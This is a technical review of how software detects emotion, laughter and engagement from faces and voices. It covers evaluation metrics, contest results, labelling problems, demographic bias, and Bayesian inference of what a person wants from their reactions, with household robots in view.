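The owner's anger detector has an F1 score of about 0.24. The same detector would score 0.84 on a test with equal numbers of angry and calm moments, because there would be fewer calm moments to mistake for anger. An F1 score is therefore a poor guide to performance in a home unless the test has a similar mix of emotions. Macro-F1, the average F1 score across all emotions, also gives every confusion the same weight. Mistaking happiness for surprise lowers the score as much as mistaking it for anger, although the second error would mislead a robot much more.

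For ratings on a scale, such as valence, researchers mostly use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2ρsₓsᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (mₓ − mᵧ)²)

x stands for the human ratings and y for the software's predictions. Their means are mₓ and mᵧ, their standard deviations are sₓ and sᵧ, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between them. The CCC is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. If predictions rise and fall exactly with the ratings but are always one standard deviation too high, ρ is still 1, but the CCC falls to 0.67. A mediocre CCC could therefore mean that the software follows changes badly, or follows them well with a constant error that would be easy to correct. When the clips come from many people, software can also get part of its score by telling cheerful speakers from gloomy ones, whereas a robot that lives with one person needs to detect changes in that person.

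These measures also leave out how confident the software was. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, checked confidence with log loss, which penalises a system for giving a low probability to the emotions that listeners chose. They tested six audio language models without extra training. All six did worse than a baseline that always gave each emotion a probability equal to its overall frequency. An agent that weighs tone of voice against other evidence needs sensible probabilities, so this failure could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

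Some tests of multimodal models are even harder to interpret. *MER-R1* (2026) uses the MME-Emotion benchmark, in which another AI model judges both the answer and the reasoning behind it. The main score averages the two, so a plausible explanation can partly make up for a wrong label.

### Results on natural behaviour

Two recent contests show most clearly how well software recognises emotion outside the laboratory. Kollias and colleagues organised the ABAW competition, which uses videos of people in everyday settings. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* describes a contest that used spontaneous speech from podcasts and drew 93 research teams.

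| Task | Contest | Measure | Winning score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight expressions in each video frame | ABAW, spring 2026 | Macro-F1 | 0.39 | Kollias and colleagues |
| Twelve action units in each video frame | ABAW, spring 2026 | Average F1 | 0.51 | Kollias and colleagues |
| Valence and arousal in each video frame | ABAW, spring 2026 | Average CCC | 0.62 | Kollias and colleagues |
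| One of eight emotions in each speech clip | Interspeech 2025 | Macro-F1 | 0.43 | Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues |
| Arousal, valence and dominance in each speech clip | Interspeech 2025 | Average CCC | 0.61 | Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* |

In the speech test, which contained 400 clips of each emotion, the winning system named the right emotion 43% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Its output is therefore informative, but it is wrong more often than right.

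Dominance, in the last row, is how much control the speaker seems to have. It was the hardest of the three ratings to predict, with a CCC of 0.50, compared with 0.64 for valence and 0.68 for arousal. The winner's average was only about 0.03 above the organisers' baseline.

The ABAW figures reflect sound as well as faces, since all three winning teams used both. Speech systems also gain from a second source. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), who organised the Interspeech challenge, single out the combination of audio and text models as effective. In *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025) added hand-made pitch and spectral features to learned ones, but their system did not win, with a macro-F1 of 0.40.

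Progress on podcast speech has been slow since then. In October 2026, Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained the main component of the 2025 winner themselves and compared it with other systems on 3,113 podcast clips. The component had a macro-F1 of 0.400. The best version of their own system was much faster but scored only slightly higher, at 0.402. The best of the six audio language models they tested, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 0.311.

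Much of that model's score came from the words. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues gave it only a transcript, it still reached 84% of its original score. They then compared models on 21 other collections of emotional speech. In the four where the sentences themselves revealed the emotion, the best language model beat the new system by 0.55 to 0.49. In the other 17, where the words didn't help, the new system won by 0.42 to 0.28. A robot that relied on such a language model might learn little from tone of voice and take "great, thanks" literally, however wearily its owner said it.

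All six language models were open and had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the largest commercial models of late 2026 may be better at using tone.

Commercial models have had some success with video. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on clips of people receiving objects from a robot while building a wooden bird feeder. Such scenes are difficult for face classifiers because people often frown when they concentrate. The researchers compared Gemini with a combination of a face classifier and an object detector, measuring how close in meaning each system's output was to sixty crowd workers' descriptions of the emotions they saw. Gemini scored about 0.86, where 1 is identical, and the combination scored 0.77.

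Gemini's advantage in recognising emotion is less certain than this suggests. When Gemini had to choose one emotion word from a list, as the face classifier did, the scores were 0.81 and 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's descriptions were also too positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, they were on average 0.46 to 0.58 more positive than the observers', depending on the version, while the older system's were 0.43 more negative. Perfect agreement would be a difference of zero, so these figures don't support Hong and colleagues' interpretation that Gemini agreed better with the observers. A robot with Gemini's bias would tend to rate its owner as happier with it than an onlooker would.

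### Acted speech and unfamiliar data

Emotion recognition scores are far higher for acted speech than for what Zhang and colleagues call in-the-wild speech. They trained Qwen2-Audio further on each of their collections and tested it on new clips from the same collection. Its macro-F1 averaged 66 out of 100 on acted speech and 40 on in-the-wild speech. On one collection with only four speakers, it scored 99.9.

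Acting may not be the main reason for the gap. The in-the-wild group includes MELD, a set of acted clips from the sitcom *Friends*, and the model still scored no more than about 40. The actors in *Friends* interrupt each other, hide what their characters feel and deliver jokes over an audience's laughter, whereas in most of the acted collections someone reads a set sentence in one clear emotion at a time. The correct label for most acted collections is also the emotion the actor was told to portray, rather than the emotion listeners heard, which is the label used for in-the-wild speech.

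Software also loses accuracy on data unlike its training data. A speech model called emotion2vec+ averaged 0.67 on the 21 collections that Bellver-Soler and colleagues used, but its developers had trained it on 17 of them. On the other four it did about as well as the new system, and on podcasts it scored only 0.24. The scores are not strictly comparable because the collections have different numbers of emotions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A developer who relied on the 0.67 average would badly overestimate how well the model would work in a home.

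Scores for faces are also lower on everyday video. OpenFace 3.0 reaches an F1 of about 0.6 for action units on two standard research collections, while the ABAW winner reached 0.51 on everyday video, though for a different set of action units.

### Whose judgement the software learns

Tests of emotion recognition on natural behaviour nearly always use observers' judgements as the correct answers. In all seven in-the-wild speech collections that Zhang and colleagues used, the labels record what listeners perceived. At least five people rated each podcast clip in the Interspeech data. The raters couldn't agree on an emotion for 15,932 of the roughly 84,000 training clips, or 19%, and the organisers left such clips out of the test.

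The test was therefore easier than real life, where a robot can't skip the moments that listeners would disagree about. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that the disputed clips, which most earlier teams had discarded, were still useful for training.

Some image collections go through even stricter filtering. *EmojiHeroVR* (2024) describes photographs of people acting out emotions while wearing virtual reality headsets, which cover the upper face. Annotators recognised the intended emotion in 72% of cases. They found happiness easy but missed anger, fear and disgust more than 40% of the time. The researchers then kept only the images in which at least two of the three annotators had recognised the intended emotion, so software tested on the collection would be tested only on expressions that most annotators could read.

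Disagreement among listeners also limits how high a program can score. Suppose 60% of all listeners would hear a clip as angry and 40% as sad. If a panel of five labelled the clip by majority vote, the label would be "angry" only about 68% of the time. The best possible program would always answer "angry" for such clips, and it would be marked wrong about a third of the time. A score well below 100% can therefore result from unstable labels as much as from a defect in the software.

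Current systems do not match human labellers in every case. In *EmoNet-Face* (2025), two people who had not taken part in the labelling compared human and machine descriptions of computer-generated faces, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human description in 71% of 999 comparisons. If the model had matched human labellers, the figure should have been close to 50%.

Some labels come partly from other software. The ABAW organisers labelled action units using both manual and automatic methods. *Smile upon the Face but Sadness in the Eyes* (2024) describes a dataset in which a model first labelled the facial expressions and experts then corrected the labels. This saves much work, but a new program that matches such labels may partly be reproducing an older program's mistakes. Unlike most collections, the same dataset also has a separate label for how participants said they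 felt.

### Observers and the people they observe

Software that matched observers perfectly could still be wrong about how people feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured this difference in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* by training models on podcast clips that listeners had rated, then testing them on recordings whose speakers had rated their own emotions. They found only two suitable collections. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues, each rated by its speaker straight afterwards. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, which the actors rated after watching themselves on video.

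In MuSE, observers and speakers did not agree at all about activation (arousal). The CCC between their ratings was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. Agreement was much better in IEMOCAP, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think a likely reason is that the IEMOCAP actors could see and hear themselves as an observer would.

The same problem affected the models, which predicted observers' ratings better than speakers' own. On the MuSE monologues, the model that worked from sound had a CCC of 0.48 with observers' ratings of activation but only 0.03 with speakers' self-ratings, so it was almost no guide to how worked up the speakers felt. The drop was smaller for valence, where a model that worked from the transcript had a CCC of 0.64 with observers' ratings and 0.31 with self-ratings. Extra training on the actors' self-ratings raised the best CCC with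 speakers' self-rated valence only slightly, to about 0.35, and ruined the sound-based model's predictions of valence.

The gap was much smaller when people talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the personal significance of each recording from 1 to 5. The same model's valence estimates had a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings for the most significant monologues, but close to zero for those rated 1 or 2. The exact numbers need confirming, because the significance ratings also came from the model and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. If the pattern holds, it will be a problem for household robots, because people will talk to them far more about chores than about things that matter to them. Someone describing a divorce will probably give a clear indication of how they feel, but someone telling the robot where to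 put the laundry will not.

People's own reports can be wrong too, but they are more useful than a stranger's impression for judging whether an agent's help was welcome.

### Who the software misreads

An average score can also hide that software treats some groups differently. Lauren Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as the smiles became broader. The study shows that the programs treated similar faces unequally, but it doesn't give an error rate for each group because nobody had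 recorded what the players were feeling.

Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021), in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested four commercial programs on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults showing known expressions. All four were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older ones. The pattern was the same in 2019 and 2020, so a year of updates had not removed it. Differences between men and women were small or absent. The age gap is a problem for companion robots, which companies often market to older people.

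For speech, the clearest differences are between languages. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the words before naming the emotion, its scores improved on six of the seven in-the-wild collections. The exception was in Urdu, which probably made up little of the model's training data. Even within one language, a few speakers can dominate a dataset. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the speakers accounted for 80% of the Interspeech data they received.

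It is difficult to tell whether newer systems have narrowed these gaps. The ABAW competition ranks each team by a single overall score, so a team could win with software that works poorly for older people or people with dark skin. Hu and colleagues trained OpenFace 3.0 on faces from varied populations, but they break down their results by head angle rather than by population. Comparing groups is also difficult because head pose and lighting can seriously distort estimates of demographic bias, according to a 2026 workshop paper summarised by Kollias and colleagues. For example, if the older people in a collection look away from the camera more often, software may seem biased against them when it actually works poorly on turned heads.

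Biased labels would remain a problem even with better photographs. If annotators tended to see anger in the neutral faces of Black men, software trained on their labels would learn to classify those faces as angry, and a test labelled by similar annotators would count its answers as correct. Researchers could detect the error only by comparing the labels with something else, such as what the men said they felt.

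## Detecting laughter and engagement

A laugh is a sound with a beginning and an end, so software can detect one without inferring what anyone feels. The best recent detectors find more than four in five laughs in ordinary phone conversations. But because people spend little of a conversation laughing, about half the laughs a detector reports can be false even if it seldom mistakes speech for laughter. Engagement, a person's momentary attention to and involvement in an interaction, is harder to detect because researchers define it differently and observers often disagree about who is engaged.

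### From sound to a laugh

Most laughter detectors work in much the same way, according to the review of the field in *Automatic Detection of Laughter in Spontaneous Conversations* (Rennie, 2025). The software cuts the recording into overlapping windows, which last from 20 milliseconds to just over a second depending on the system. It describes the sound in each window with a set of numbers, and a classifier turns these into a probability that the window contains laughter. The software then smooths the probabilities over time and joins neighbouring windows above some threshold into a single event, such as a laugh from 12.3 to 13.1 seconds.

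The detector usually needs more than one window at a time, because a laugh is often a string of bursts separated by silences, and a 20-millisecond window might fall entirely within a silence. Wolter (2022), in *A Machine Learning Model for Laughter Detection*, describes a 2006 system by Knox that classified each 10-millisecond slice of sound using the 37 slices before it and the 37 after.

Like emotion recognisers, newer laughter detectors often replace hand-chosen features with embeddings, the internal numbers of a large speech model. Rennie trained a small neural network to detect laughter from Whisper's embeddings. Scored on whole laughs in a collection of 60 phone conversations, the new detector had a precision of 82% and a recall of 84%. The best older method Rennie reproduced had a precision of 16% and a recall of 48%.

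Smoothing removes brief false alarms, but it can also remove brief laughs, and many laughs last less than a second. When Rennie added a smoothing filter to the Whisper detector, precision rose to 93% and recall fell to 57%.

Unvoiced laughs are also harder to detect than voiced ones. Voiced laughs sound song-like, whereas unvoiced laughs are snorts or grunts made without the vocal folds, and detectors easily confuse them with breathing. Some earlier studies made the task easier by putting unvoiced laughs in a separate class or leaving them out. A robot with a detector built that way could keep missing the laughs of someone who laughs through their nose, and so underestimate how often they are amused.

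### Clean and noisy recordings

In *Robust Laughter Detection in Noisy Environments*, Gillick, Deng and colleagues (2021) found that earlier detectors worked fairly well in controlled settings but much worse with background noise. Their own detector classifies spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. As Wolter explains, they distorted the training recordings by shifting the pitch, stretching the timing, adding echo and blanking out parts of the spectrogram, which makes a network less dependent on one kind of recording.

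The detector outperformed an older design in nearly every comparison, but it did poorly on recordings of research meetings. Wolter retrained it on the meetings, which improved the results, but not enough for the intended use of automatically unmuting people in video calls when they laughed. Stretches of the recordings that Wolter had assumed were silent contained other people's speech, picked up faintly by the microphone. A robot in a living room would have the same trouble with nearby conversation.

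Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction and Reflection of Positive Experiences through Resurfacing Laughter-indexed Everyday Moments*, compared five laughter detectors while building a wearable device that saves moments when its wearer laughs. They tested the detectors on phone conversations and a more varied set of clips from online videos. The table gives their results for three of the detectors, along with Rennie's.

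| Detector | Recordings | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillick and colleagues' | Clips of phone calls | 88% | 64% | Fang and colleagues |
| Gillick and colleagues' | Online video clips | 95% | 58% | Fang and colleagues |
| Omine and colleagues' | Clips of phone calls | 91% | 76% | Fang and colleagues |
| Omine and colleagues' | Online video clips | 100% | 65% | Fang and colleagues |
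| Speechmatics, a commercial service | Clips of phone calls | 100% | 33% | Fang and colleagues |
| Speechmatics, a commercial service | Online video clips | 100% | 52% | Fang and colleagues |
| Whisper embeddings | Whole phone conversations | 82% | 84% | Rennie |

The perfect precision on online clips is less impressive than it looks because the set was balanced between laughter and other vocal sounds, which left relatively few chances for a false alarm. All the recall figures for these clips are also multiples of 1/31, which suggests the test contained only 31 laughs.

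The detectors were much worse at finding when someone laughed. On 39 clips with precisely marked boundaries, none matched more than 18 of the 48 laughs. The most accurate detector, the commercial service, was wrong about the starting time of the laughs it matched by 0.8 seconds on average, and it took four to six seconds to return an answer. A robot that tells a joke and moves straight on to another topic might attribute the laugh to the new topic.

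Results also vary widely between languages. *MultiLinguahah* (Callejas, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on audience laughter in stand-up comedy, counting a laugh as found if the detected and true intervals overlapped by at least 30% of their combined length. The detector by Omine and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.68 in American English, 0.36 in Spanish from Spain and 0.26 in French. Callejas and colleagues attribute these differences to its underlying speech model, which was trained on English. Training on English can't fully explain the results, because the detector scored 0.71 in Hungarian and only 0.19 on the American sitcom *Friends*, where the laughs are longer.

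Their own method needs no labelled laughs. It removes the voices from the recording, cuts what remains into separate sounds, and uses an outlier-detection algorithm to tell laughter from music and other noise. It scored 0.54 in French and 0.91 on *Friends*. But it is designed for an audience laughing behind a performer. For a robot with one owner, the laugh and the voice come from the same person, so removing the voice might remove the laugh too.

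Video can help when audio alone is not enough to detect smiles and laughter. *Social-MAE* (2025) describes a model that sorts 1.2-second clips of conversation into smiles, laughter and neutral expressions. It had an F1 score of 0.55 from audio alone, 0.73 from video alone and 0.78 from both. The audio score was probably lower largely because smiles make no sound.

Identifying the type of a laugh is still harder than detecting it. In *SMILE-Next* (2026), language models trained on laughter tasks detected laughter almost perfectly on the paper's own test, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, but scored only about 0.7 at naming its type. Callejas and colleagues point out that people also laugh when they are embarrassed, angry or sad, so a detector that doesn't identify the type gives a cooperative agent little useful feedback.

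### Why many alarms are false

*Detection of social signals for recognizing engagement in human-robot interaction* (Lala, Inoue and colleagues, 2017) tested a laughter detector on 9,320 segments of speech from conversations with a robot. Only 6.3% of the segments, or about 587, contained laughter. Suppose a detector caught 80% of these and raised a false alarm on 5% of the other 8,733. It would flag about 470 segments correctly and 437 wrongly, so only 52% of its detections would be right.

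In general, if a share p of segments contain laughter, and the detector has recall r and false alarm rate f, the share of its alarms that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Precision depends heavily on p, which depends on the person rather than the software. If an owner laughed in only 1% of segments, about 14% of the laughs the same detector reported would be real. In the original example, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision from 52% to 84%, while catching every laugh would raise it only to 57%.

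Real detectors have done worse than this. *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports a detector that caught 199 of the 237 turns in which children laughed. It also raised false alarms on 2,440 of the 13,494 turns without laughter, so only about one alarm in thirteen was right, even though its overall accuracy was 82%.

Accuracy can even make a useless detector look better than a useful one. The detector that Lala and colleagues built from pitch, loudness and timing had an accuracy of 92.7%, while a program that never reported laughter would have scored 93.7%. Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random moment of laughter than to a random moment without it. *Which Model is Best* (Rennie, Perepelkina and Vinciarelli, 2022) tested earlier methods on 60 spontaneous conversations. The best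 had an AUC of about 90%, but its precision was 14%.

Some of the highest published scores come from tests in which laughter is artificially common. Rennie describes two teams that used the same Hungarian collection of conversations. One tested on 332 clips of laughter and 331 of speech, and reported F1 scores of 91 to 98%. The other kept the natural proportion, about 8% laughter, and scored 15%. The teams used different methods, so the proportion of laughter may not explain the whole gap.

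A second source of evidence can make up for a low base rate. Suppose the robot in the first example also has a camera that detects a smile in 70% of segments with laughter and 20% of segments without it. If the camera and microphone err independently, a laughter detection accompanied by a smile is correct about 79% of the time, up from 52%. A developer can also raise the detector's threshold so that it reports only the clearest laughs. The people Fang and colleagues interviewed preferred this because they minded false detections more than missed laughs.

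A robot that compares many jokes may not need every report of laughter to be right. If its owner laughs at 40% of puns and 10% of riddles, the detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will report laughter after 35% of puns and about 12% of riddles, so puns still rank higher. This works only if false alarms are equally likely after both kinds of joke. Rennie found that the older detectors' false alarms came mostly from speech, so a riddle that made people talk could look funnier than it was.

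### What engagement means

*Automatic Context-Driven Inference of Engagement in HMI*, a survey by Salam, Celiktutan and colleagues (2022), lists about a dozen definitions of engagement. Some describe a state of mind, such as the one that makes a user want to be there. A definition widely used in robotics describes the process by which two or more participants establish, maintain and end their connection. Others refer to the value a person places on staying in the interaction.

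Researchers often divide engagement into emotional, cognitive and behavioural parts, and a person can have one without another. A student can follow every instruction and still be bored. Another who stares out of the window may be thinking hard about the lecture.

Usage is how long or how often people use a product. Companies often call this engagement too, but the two can differ widely. Someone might listen intently to a voice assistant for two minutes while it explains a tax form, then not use it again for a month. Someone else might leave it playing rain sounds all night, which adds eight hours of usage with hardly any engagement. Software can measure usage with a clock, but measuring engagement requires first deciding what counts as being engaged, and researchers have no common scale for this. They also disagree about whether to label single video frames or longer stretches.

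### How Lala and colleagues estimated engagement

Lala and colleagues used ERICA, an android built to look like a young Japanese woman. Visitors came to a university laboratory to see a professor, who was temporarily out. ERICA played the professor's secretary and chatted with them about their hobbies, student life and android robots. Voice actors in another room spoke for her and controlled her head movements. The researchers recorded 91 of these conversations, each 5 to 20 minutes long.

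In an earlier experiment, observers identified nodding, laughter, gaze and backchannels (short responses such as "mm" and "uh-huh" that show someone is listening) as signs of engagement. The observers also considered facial expressions important, but the researchers left these out because they were harder to label. The researchers looked only at what visitors did while ERICA was speaking, so laughter during a visitor's own story did not affect the estimate.

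The four detectors varied in quality:

- **Nodding:** A neural network followed the angle and speed of the head. It found 76% of nods, with a precision of 61%.
- **Laughter:** The detector found 22% of laughs from the sound alone, with a precision of 34%. Adding features from a transcript raised these figures to 46% and 59%. But human transcribers had written out laughs as "hahaha", which a live speech recogniser might not do.
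- **Backchannels:** With the transcript, the detector found 93% and had a precision of 91%. Even without it, the figures were 75% and 82%.
- **Gaze:** The system checked whether the visitor's head pointed within a 30-centimetre sphere around ERICA's head for ten seconds without a break. It found 58% of such looks, with a precision of 50%.

To label engagement, the researchers asked 12 observers to watch videos of 20 other conversations and mark when the visitor's engagement became high. They told the observers that engagement meant how interested the visitor was in the conversation and how willing they were to continue it. Interest and willingness can differ, for example when a bored visitor stays out of politeness or an interested one has to catch a train.

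The observers' labels were inconsistent. Agreement was highest when a visitor had looked at ERICA for ten seconds without a break, but the correlation between observers was still only 0.375. A correlation of 1 would mean that they ranked moments in the same order.

Lala and colleagues built the disagreement into their model instead of averaging it away. Each of the four signals is either present or absent during one of ERICA's turns, which gives 16 possible combinations. The model assumes that there are three types of observer, who respond to these combinations differently. One type might attach great importance to laughter and another might ignore it. For observer i and a combination of signals x, the probability that the observer considers the visitor engaged is

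P(engaged | x, i) = θᵢ₁φ₁ₓ + θᵢ₂φ₂ₓ + θᵢ₃φ₃ₓ

Here θᵢ₁ is the probability that observer i is of the first type, and φ₁ₓ is the probability that someone of the first type sees engagement in combination x. Suppose an observer belongs to the three types with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities that these types see engagement in a laugh without a steady gaze are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The model's estimate of the probability that this observer sees engagement in such a laugh is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.61.

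With signals that people had labelled by hand, the model achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.650, or 0.669 when its input also included whether the visitor had been engaged in the previous turn. With the automatic detectors, it scored 0.615 and 0.620. This measure summarises precision at every level of recall. Random guessing would score the share of turns that observers labelled as engaged, rather than 0.5, so the scores alone don't show how much the model had learned.

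Replacing the hand labels with automatic detection lowered the scores by at most 0.05, although some of the detectors were poor. Backchannels were easy to detect and may have made up for missed laughs. Better detectors would therefore have improved this model only slightly. Even with perfect detectors, the model would estimate how engaged an observer thought the visitor was, and the experiment did not compare this with how engaged the visitors felt.

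A robot in someone's home also has no observer i, so its designers would have to choose one of the three observer types or average over them. The robot's conclusions about the same owner could change with that choice.

### Engagement on video

Video of students is a common source of data for engagement detectors. Salam and colleagues describe DAiSEE, a collection of webcam recordings of 112 people watching a video tutorial. Each clip is rated from 0 to 3 for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration. In another collection, crowd workers sorted recordings of 78 students into four levels, from disengaged to highly engaged. For robots, the UE-HRI collection contains 54 conversations with a Pepper robot that stood in a public place for 56 days. Outside observers labeled the conversations.

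Such labels can be heavily unbalanced. People who stop to talk to a robot in a public place do so by choice, so many will probably look interested until they walk away. Software that labelled everyone "engaged" would look accurate but miss everyone who was losing interest, and those are the people a tutor or a robot most needs to notice.

Asking people how engaged they were has other drawbacks. A questionnaire after the session depends on memory and gives one answer for an experience that may have varied from minute to minute. Some researchers have instead used pop-up questions during the session, but these interrupt the activity. The choice of question also matters. In one collection of conversations between people and a robot, the engagement labels came from asking participants how much they had enjoyed the interaction.

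Other teams have combined the two sources, for example by counting someone as disengaged only if both the person and an observer say so. A student who reports being bored but keeps a polite expression would then not count as disengaged.

The same behaviour can also mean different things in different people. Extroverted and introverted students show the same state of mind in different ways, and someone with ADHD may move around more while still listening. Salam and colleagues found few systems that account for such conditions. They report that models designed for one gender were more accurate than general ones in some settings.

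Context can help when a person's face shows little. *Detecting User Engagement in Everyday Conversations* (Yu, Aoki and Woodruff, 2004) estimated a silent listener's engagement from their own engagement a moment earlier and that of the current speaker. *Multimodal Fusion with LLMs for Engagement Prediction in Natural Conversation* (Ma, Joo and colleagues, 2024) turned several kinds of recorded behaviour into a written transcript and used a language model to predict engagement from it. A language model that can read the conversation might recognise that someone looked away because the other person had pointed at something.

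### Attention to unpleasant things

People pay close attention to many things they would rather not deal with. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that negative information attracts more attention than positive information and stays on people's minds. If a household robot said it smelled gas, its owner would probably stop talking, turn to face it and listen closely. By most behavioural measures, the owner could be more engaged at that moment than during ordinary use of the robot.

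The cues in the ERICA study would not reliably separate these cases. A visitor who found the android unsettling might watch her face for ten seconds and laugh nervously. A confused visitor might nod and say "uh-huh" while trying to work out what she meant. The students who struggled with a deliberately frustrating web form in the experiment by Hoque and colleagues presumably kept their eyes on the screen too.

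Researchers disagree about whether confusion and frustration count as disengagement. Some of the research on learning that Salam and colleagues survey treats both as signs of disengagement, along with boredom. DAiSEE rates them separately from engagement, so a student can be both highly engaged and highly confused. Separate ratings are more useful to a tutor, which should respond differently to a student who has stopped listening and one who is listening hard but can't follow. An agent could also estimate valence to tell pleasant attention from unpleasant attention, but valence is difficult to detect, particularly when people are talking about everyday matters.

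Salam and colleagues describe research on children who learned together with the help of a robot. The researchers introduced the idea of productive engagement, the level of engagement at which people learn the most, and argued that children who are too engaged may learn less. A robot tutor that tried to keep engagement as high as possible could therefore reduce how much a child learns.

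## From a detected reaction to an estimate of what someone wants

Once software has detected a smile, an agent still has to work out what the person wants. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can do this if the agent knows how likely a smile is for each thing the person might want. Nobody knows these probabilities well for faces and laughter, and an agent that assumes the wrong ones can become more certain of a false conclusion with each smile.

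### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues call the task learning from implicit human feedback and define it by eight items:

⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

Five of them belong to any reinforcement learning problem. S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the probability that an action leads from one state to another, d₀ the probability of each starting state and γ the discount factor. The other three concern the person:

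- Rᴴ is the person's reward function, which the agent can't see.
- Xᴴ is the set of reactions the agent might observe. They can arrive at any time, not just when the agent acts.
- Ξ is the probability of each reaction, given Rᴴ and what has happened so far.

The agent has to collect as much reward as possible under Rᴴ. Its observation model is its estimate of Ξ. The states in S have to include everything that affects the person's reactions. In a home, that would include their mood and the phone call they have just taken. Cui and colleagues also assume that Rᴴ stays the same over time, although the person's reactions may change as they get to know the task and the agent. Someone who wants jokes in the evening and silence in the morning fits this assumption only if the state includes the time of day.

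Suppose that the agent sees reaction x after a series of events h. Bayes' rule gives its new belief in any candidate reward function R:

P(R | x, h) = Ξ(x | h, R) P(R) / Σ Ξ(x | h, R′) P(R′)

P(R) is the belief before the reaction, and the sum runs over all the candidates R′. In practice, the agent has only a detector's output y, so it replaces Ξ(x | h, R) with

P(y | h, R) = Σ P(y | x) Ξ(x | h, R)

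where the sum runs over all the reactions that could have produced that output. The detector's error rates determine P(y | x), while Ξ depends on the person.

Cui and colleagues used a game in which a simulated taxi runs into three kinds of object, worth +6, −1 and −5 points. The agent isn't told which object is worth what, so there are six possible assignments. A neural network estimates from an observer's face which of the three scores has just occurred. As a shortcut, the agent weights each assignment by the probability the network gives to the matching score. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and the network gives 60% to +6, 25% to −1 and 15% to −5. If all six assignments were equally likely before, the two in which roadblocks are worth +6 rise from 17% to 30% each, the two with −1 fall to 12.5% each, and the two with −5 fall to 7.5% each. The next collision updates these figures again.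 The shortcut assumes that the assignment doesn't change how often people smile or frown overall.

The agent's starting belief mattered a good deal. Cui and colleagues tried six, and the agent eventually found the right assignment from four of them. A belief that put 90% probability on an assignment with the two penalties swapped was the hardest to correct, probably because people's faces looked much the same after a small loss as after a large one. They recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is a good reason not to.

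### A smile at the music

Suppose a robot is playing music and assigns equal probability to its owner liking or disliking the music. An owner who likes the music smiles during 60% of songs, and one who dislikes it smiles during 30%, out of politeness. The robot's smile detector reports a smile in 80% of the songs with one and 10% of the songs without one.

If the owner likes the music, the robot will detect a smile during a given song with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If the owner doesn't like it, the probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. One detected smile raises the robot's belief that its owner likes the music from 50% to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.31), or about 63%. A song with no detected smile lowers it from 50% to about 41%.

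| Detector | Smiles during disliked songs | Belief in liking after one detected smile |
|---|---|---|
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 30% | 63% |
| Perfect | 30% | 67% |
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 5% | 79% |
| Perfect | 5% | 92% |

A perfect detector would add only four percentage points, because it would detect polite smiles as well as sincere ones. The robot would learn much more from an owner who seldom smiled out of politeness, even with the imperfect detector.

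Repeated detections add up only if they are separate pieces of evidence. A camera that takes 30 frames a second will record the same smile dozens of times. If the robot treated ten of those frames as ten independent smiles, its belief would jump from 50% to over 99%. An owner with guests may also smile through every song of the evening for the guests' sake, and 20 such smiles are hardly better evidence than one.

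The cruder alternative is to give the agent a point for each detected smile. This can work when the agent only has to rank similar options, such as jazz and folk for an owner who is equally polite about both. But suppose the owner never smiles in silence. A robot that counts smiles would keep playing music it knew the owner disliked, because the owner still smiles during 30% of those songs, whereas a robot that infers what the owner wants would turn the music off.

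Counting smiles also assumes that a smile always means approval, an assumption Cui and colleagues note in several earlier projects. In their own recordings, smiles were common but not strongly associated with good or bad events, though they caution that this might be specific to their game.

### Reasoning back from an emotion

If emotions arise when people compare an event with what they want and expect, an observer who knows the event and the emotion can infer what the person wanted and expected. Psychologists call this inverse or reverse appraisal. For example, when someone opens a gift and looks happy and surprised, an observer can conclude that they wanted it and didn't expect it.

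Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write this as another application of Bayes' rule. The observer sees an outcome o and an expression x, and wants to know the person's beliefs b and desires d:

P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) Σ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

The sum runs over every emotion e the person might be feeling, so the observer never has to decide which one it was. P(e | b, d, o) is the chance that someone with those beliefs and desires would feel e after that outcome, and P(x | e) is the chance that they would then show x.

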